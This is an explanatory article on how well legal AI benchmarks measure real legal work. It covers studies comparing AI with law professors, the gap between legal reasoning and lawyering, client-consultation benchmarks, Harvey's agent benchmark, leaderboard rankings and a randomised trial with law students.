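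The conditions favoured the AI systems, because professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. A professor with half an hour might have done much better. Hiding who wrote each answer was an important precaution, because participants in *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* rated documents as more correct when they were labelled as written by a person.

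Salinas and colleagues also tried to limit the effect of length. They told both systems to aim for about 90 words and never exceed 155, based on sample answers the professors had written earlier. Longer answers were still more likely to win, and length was the strongest predictor among the seven text features they measured. But the AI systems won more often than those features predicted, so the features explain only part of their advantage. The rest could come from better legal content or from some quality of the writing that they didn't measure. Unlike Yang and colleagues, they didn't reverse the lengths.

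### What a preference says about the law

Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that the AI met the latent professional standard by which lawyers judge each other's arguments. The professors agreed with each other more than a shared preference for AI answers would explain, even on questions of legal policy. But the standard they shared may have included more than law, because the instructions told them to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, then make one overall choice. A clear answer with a minor legal error could therefore beat a correct but confusing one.

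The low rate of harmful answers is arguably better evidence of doctrinal skill than the win rate. An answer can win because the other answer is worse, but professors would probably flag one that seriously misstated contract law. Another relevant result is that Gemini won 74 percent of its comparisons with professors on questions that required applying the law to new facts, such as the one about the swimming race. However, the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer and only ten as unclear because of a vague standard or a lack of settled authority. The study is therefore good evidence that these systems can explain basic contract law at least as well as a professor writing quickly, but weaker evidence that they can handle a question like Jonas's claim.

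### Ranking answers and explaining the result

An expert who compares two answers has to pick a winner, even when both are bad. In one BigLaw Bench task, a model must separate statements that are not hearsay from hearsay that courts admit anyway. Harvey reports that many early models confused the two groups and some reversed them. A lawyer comparing answers from two such models would still have had to choose one, perhaps the one that explained its mistake more clearly. Under a rubric, both answers would have failed, and the scoring would have shown why.

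A rubric also provides a fixed standard for measuring progress, although models now score close to the maximum on BigLaw Bench. Comparing answers can still separate the best models, and it lets examiners credit a good argument that the rubric's author did not foresee. But if an examiner has to choose between the two solutions to Clara's case, the choice may show only which reading of "provoked" the examiner shares, so the examiner should be able to call them equally good.

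Whether comparison saves time depends on the number of answers. Three answers require three rubric scores or three comparisons, and the comparisons take less than half as long. At the lawyers' median pace, scoring 12 answers would take about 57 minutes, but comparing all 66 pairs would take just over two hours. The Bradley-Terry model can rank the answers from only some of the pairs, though the ranking is less certain.

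Yang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by giving lawyers a rubric to guide their comparisons. An examiner could also include a few answers with known grades in the comparisons. If a model's solution to Clara's case regularly beat student solutions of similar length that had barely passed, it would probably deserve a pass too.

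## Do benchmark scores predict performance in legal work?

A student who solves Clara's case reads that she has looked after the dog for eight months and that Jonas stepped on its tail by accident. A lawyer would have to get these facts from Jonas, who might say that the dog attacked him for no reason, insist that the sister must pay because owners always do, and never mention the tail. A lawyer who accepted his account would sue the wrong person and miss the best argument against the claim.

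Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that legal benchmarks can't show how well models help people who arrive with a messy story. They separate legal reasoning, which applies doctrine to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes turning a messy story into such a question. The experts who write benchmark questions have already put the facts in order, removed irrelevant ones and made clear what stage the dispute has reached. Because the model starts with this work done, its score is an upper bound on how well it would help someone whose facts are still unsorted.

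### People without lawyers

The first of the argument's two premises is that people without lawyers write differently from lawyers. This matters because about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. Lou and Shin cite a survey in which federal judges and court clerks complained that people without lawyers omit important facts or bury them in a long story. In an experiment with a mock online court, laypeople and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges who did not know who had written each claim generally rated the laypeople's lower.

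For the other premise, that models do worse with this kind of writing, Lou and Shin rely on research from outside law. One study found that models make less use of information in the middle of a long text than at its beginning or end. Another found that training models to reason made them 24 percent worse, on average, at declining questions they could not answer. Lou and Shin infer that the training behind rising benchmark scores may harm people who leave out facts, and that AI could therefore widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without.

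The prediction about a widening gap is the weakest part of the argument. The study of declining questions dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Many people without lawyers also have no other help, so a model could leave them better off even if it serves lawyers better. That depends on how much harm its mistakes do, and Lou and Shin point out that people without legal training are the least likely to notice those mistakes.

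Their claim that every legal benchmark they know of starts from material prepared by lawyers is also slightly overstated. LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks include posts that laypeople wrote on a legal forum, although an expert supplied the question.

### Typos and scenery

To illustrate the gap, Lou and Shin altered 100 English four-option multiple-choice questions from LEXam and gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one test, they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. In another, they placed the question between two blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery and removed the line breaks so the layout would not show where the question began. They also inserted two sentences about scenery between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

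The models generally got fewer questions right after each kind of change, though adding more typos did not always lower the score. The ranking of the three models changed in every test. But with only 100 questions, a score near 50 percent has a sampling error of five points, so some of these changes in rank could be due to chance. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it.

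Few people make a typo in every second word, and a typo can change the facts. In Lou and Shin's example, Dr. Genius values a property "on demand of Katrina", which the typos turn into "no demand fo Katrina". The bigger limitation is that the altered questions still contain all the necessary facts and the correct option. The experiment therefore doesn't test omissions or mistaken legal beliefs, which matter most to the argument. Testing those requires a task that lets the model ask for more information.

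### Asking the client

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains such tasks for Chinese law. Its 850 questions cover client consultation, case analysis and the drafting of legal documents, and have about 12,500 rubric items in total, or roughly 15 per question.

In the consultations, people tell their stories vaguely or emotionally and leave out important facts, sometimes because those facts hurt their case. Some also misname the problem. For example, a person who lost money in an investment scheme may complain of fraud when the offence is illegal fundraising. Each rubric item is a missing fact that could decide the case, and the model has to ask about it. In Jonas's case, the model would earn points for asking what happened just before the bite and who had been looking after the dog.

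Asking those questions takes doctrinal skill, because only someone who knows that provocation is a defence has a reason to ask about the moments before the bite. Getting Jonas to admit that he stepped on the tail is a different skill that depends on trust and tact, and a list of missing facts can't measure it.

The case analysis tasks give clearer facts and test how the model applies the rules to them. Shi and colleagues illustrate the grading with a couple who divorced on paper to get access to housing, kept living together and later disputed lottery winnings. The answer correctly gave each of them half and earned all 10 points for the conclusion, but it left out why they had divorced, missed one of the two governing articles, and treated a receipt as a matter of fraud without considering serious misunderstanding. A judge with the rubric gave it 49 points out of 80, while a judge without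 one gave it 76.5. A client who relied on the second score would think the answer nearly perfect, though one chosen example doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and none performed strongly overall. They used a language model to do the grading and report that it agreed with human experts.

If a benchmark rewards questions, a model could score well by asking about everything. *LexPilot* (2026), another Chinese benchmark, guards against this. Of its 864 civil consultations, half lack a critical detail and half are complete. A model must decide whether it has enough information, draw out any missing detail, and then predict the court's decision. A model that always asked for more would be wrong to do so in half of the consultations. The cases come from real judgments, in which courts granted about a third of the claims, granted another third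 in part and dismissed the rest, so a model could not do well by always predicting the same outcome either.

A larger benchmark of this kind, SG-LegalClarify, appeared in November 2026. It covers 19 models and 1,860 scenarios from ten areas of Singapore law, and its tests include whether the models recognise that information is missing (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*).

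### Explaining the law and finding local help

A person who understands their rights may still need somebody to represent them. In November 2026 Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, a philanthropic funder, published a test of how well models explain people's rights and help them find representation. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026), 23 models advised simulated clients in 252 scenarios under the law of six US states. The models could search the web and ask follow-up questions. GPT-5 played the client, and an automated grader scored each conversation against a rubric written by experts.

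The models met 78 to 87 percent of the criteria for explaining legal concepts, but only 30 to 50 percent of those for naming a specific service, such as a legal aid office or a court's self-help centre. Twenty-one of the models included a national directory in at least 70 percent of their final responses. A person given a directory still has to work out which of the listed programmes serves their area.

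Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* reports that Qwen scored highest on the Access to Justice Benchmark, with 76.37 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Meta's Wonder Full followed with 74.94 and 74.68 percent, and Vals AI considers the top three too close to separate. No model reached 80 percent, the standard Vals AI set for a dependable first contact.

The most useful result of this test is how well a model does on explanations and referrals separately, which the single total doesn't show. A model that explains eviction law well but sends a tenant to the wrong office has doctrinal skill and still gives poor help. Developers would have to fix the referrals with better local information rather than better legal reasoning. The explanations are also the part of the test closest to what LegalBench and LEXam measure, so high scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model makes referrals.

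GPT-5 is probably an easier client than most people because it can describe a problem clearly and answer follow-up questions directly. A frightened tenant may misunderstand a question or stop replying. Even a correct referral may not lead to help. Legal aid organisations turned away 49 percent of requests in a 2022 study cited by EconoTimes and conducted by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. The benchmark does not record whether anyone found a lawyer or resolved a dispute.

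### A folder of documents

Lawyers who use AI at a firm have different needs, because they can sort the facts themselves and check the result. In its May 2026 launch post for the Legal Agent Benchmark, Harvey argued that existing tests, including LegalBench and LEXam, did not show how well AI agents handle long legal tasks. The benchmark's first version has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 criteria written by experts, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). That is about 60 criteria per task. Harvey sells AI agents to law firms, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them.

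In each task, an agent receives a set of files and must produce a piece of legal work, such as a Word document with tracked changes. It can search, read and edit the files and run commands. Vals AI, which tests models on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, disables internet access. The agent has to find the relevant facts in the documents, but whoever built the task has already chosen those documents. The agent also can't ask a client about anything the files leave out.

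A task counts as resolved only if the submission meets every criterion. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge each submission, and Vals AI averages their pass rates. In the 19 November 2026 table, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3 percent of the criteria but resolved only 27.1 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6 percent and resolved 16.3 percent.

If the private tasks have about 60 criteria each, as tasks in the first version do on average, Gemini 4 Argon misses about two per task. That is a much better draft than a supervising lawyer would expect from the 27 percent score. But the lawyer may have to check all 60 points to find the missing two, so the time saved could be small.

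Models lose some points for reasons unrelated to law. Vals AI found that its judges could not see tracked changes in submitted files, which kept them from grading contract edits properly until Vals AI fixed the problem. Harvey later removed 17 criteria that no submission could satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. An update also stopped runs from failing when the text grew too long for the model to process. A lawyer would want to know about such failures, since they leave no draft to use, but they don't show that a model lacks doctrinal skill.

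Artificial Analysis, another testing company, runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark on 120 private tasks. Vals AI warns that the two companies' results are not comparable, so even on a test of practical work, scores depend heavily on the software around the model.

Harvey's tasks also end with a document rather than the decision or settlement that ends a dispute. *A Benchmark for Long-Horizon Reasoning with Dispute Resolution* draws research tasks from real disputes and their resolutions. It proposes ten general criteria for a good answer, such as factual accuracy, reasoning and support from citations. Using real disputes makes the starting point more realistic, but meeting the criteria would not show whether the advice would have helped a client.

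### Do the rankings agree?

If academic benchmarks predicted practical skill, the same models should do well on both academic and practical tests. Vals AI runs several legal benchmarks, so some models appear in more than one of its tables. The next table compares five models' ranks on Harvey's benchmark with their ranks near the top of other tables. LegalBench is the academic test. Immigration Bench has 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law for seven types of user.

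| Model | Place on other legal benchmarks | Place on Harvey's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | LegalBench: 3rd (88.30%) | 1st (27.08%) |
| Wonder Full | Immigration Bench: 3rd (71.22%); Access to Justice: 3rd (74.68%) | 5th (23.33%) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Access to Justice: 1st (76.37%) | 14th (15.42%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Access to Justice: 2nd (74.94%) | 28th (10.42%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Immigration Bench: 2nd (72.14%) | 29th (9.17%) |

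The Qwen model on Harvey's benchmark is a version labelled 0902, which may differ from the one in the Access to Justice test.

Wonder Full and Claude Sonnet 5.5 score almost the same on the Access to Justice Benchmark, but Wonder Full resolves more than twice as many of Harvey's tasks. A 13-point gap on 120 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance. A firm that compared only their Access to Justice scores would miss this difference.

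Rankings on other benchmarks agree more closely. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 75.44 percent, and Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranks it second. Claude Fable 5 leads LegalBench and scored near the top of Legal Research Bench. These three benchmarks grade models' answers to questions, whereas Harvey's has agents work with files.

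The four Claude models in Harvey's table resolve only 4.2 to 10.4 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, ranks 37th of 44 models with 5 percent, almost level with the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Claude models lead LegalBench and Immigration Bench, so a lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to explain why they fail nearly all of Harvey's tasks. A shared pattern in how they use the tools or lay out documents, for example, seems more likely, though Vals AI does not give an explanation. Because a submission must meet every criterion to pass, one such pattern could make most submissions fail.

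These models all come from the top of at least one table, so they can't show how closely the benchmarks agree across all models. The top LegalBench scores are also so close that their order could hardly predict anything. A proper comparison would need weak, average and strong models, and would probably show that LegalBench predicts practical scores quite well, because bigger and newer models tend to do better on both.

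That result would be evidence about legal skill in particular only if LegalBench predicted practical scores better than a chemistry quiz or other non-legal test did. Vals AI probably has enough data to check this, since it has tested Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, on about thirty legal and non-legal benchmarks.

### Evidence from people doing legal work

All these comparisons use one benchmark to predict another. Stronger evidence would come from people doing legal work with models whose benchmark scores are known. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this with a randomised trial in which law students completed six realistic legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research product called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 percent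 with o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI.

In the earlier trial, GPT-4 had saved students time but barely improved their work. Since o1-preview was a stronger reasoning model than GPT-4, the two trials suggest that progress on benchmarks can carry over to legal work. The evidence is indirect because the trials used different tasks and students.

Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis but also introduced some invented material. Those who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, made about as many such errors as students without AI. A score for legal reasoning alone would not have shown this difference. Legal Tech Monitor reports a similar pattern in Vals AI's 2025 comparison of lawyers, ChatGPT and legal research products, where the legal products still did better on trustworthiness and citing sources. Lawyers usually buy a product, and its search software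 and databases can matter as much as the model inside it.

The trial tested o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how much the models of late 2026 would help. The participants were students working on prepared tasks. They had no client to interview or reassure, and they did not have to decide whether a case was worth bringing.

Newer evidence from legal practice consists mostly of reported failures. Lou and Shin mention court filings by people without lawyers that contained invented citations, and a leading law firm that admitted to AI errors in a filing in April 2026. The law firm's case shows that legal training does not guarantee that someone will catch a model's mistakes. Reports like these don't give an error rate, because nobody counts the filings in which AI caused no problem, and a mistake that a court overlooks goes unreported.

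A direct test of prediction would need more than two AI tools. Legal aid offices could randomly assign each new client's case to a lawyer using one of several models with widely different benchmark scores. Independent lawyers could then check whether the file contains the important facts and whether the advice rests on the governing law, and the offices could track each client's outcome. If the models with higher scores led to better legal analysis but no better interviews, the benchmarks would predict doctrinal skill but little else.
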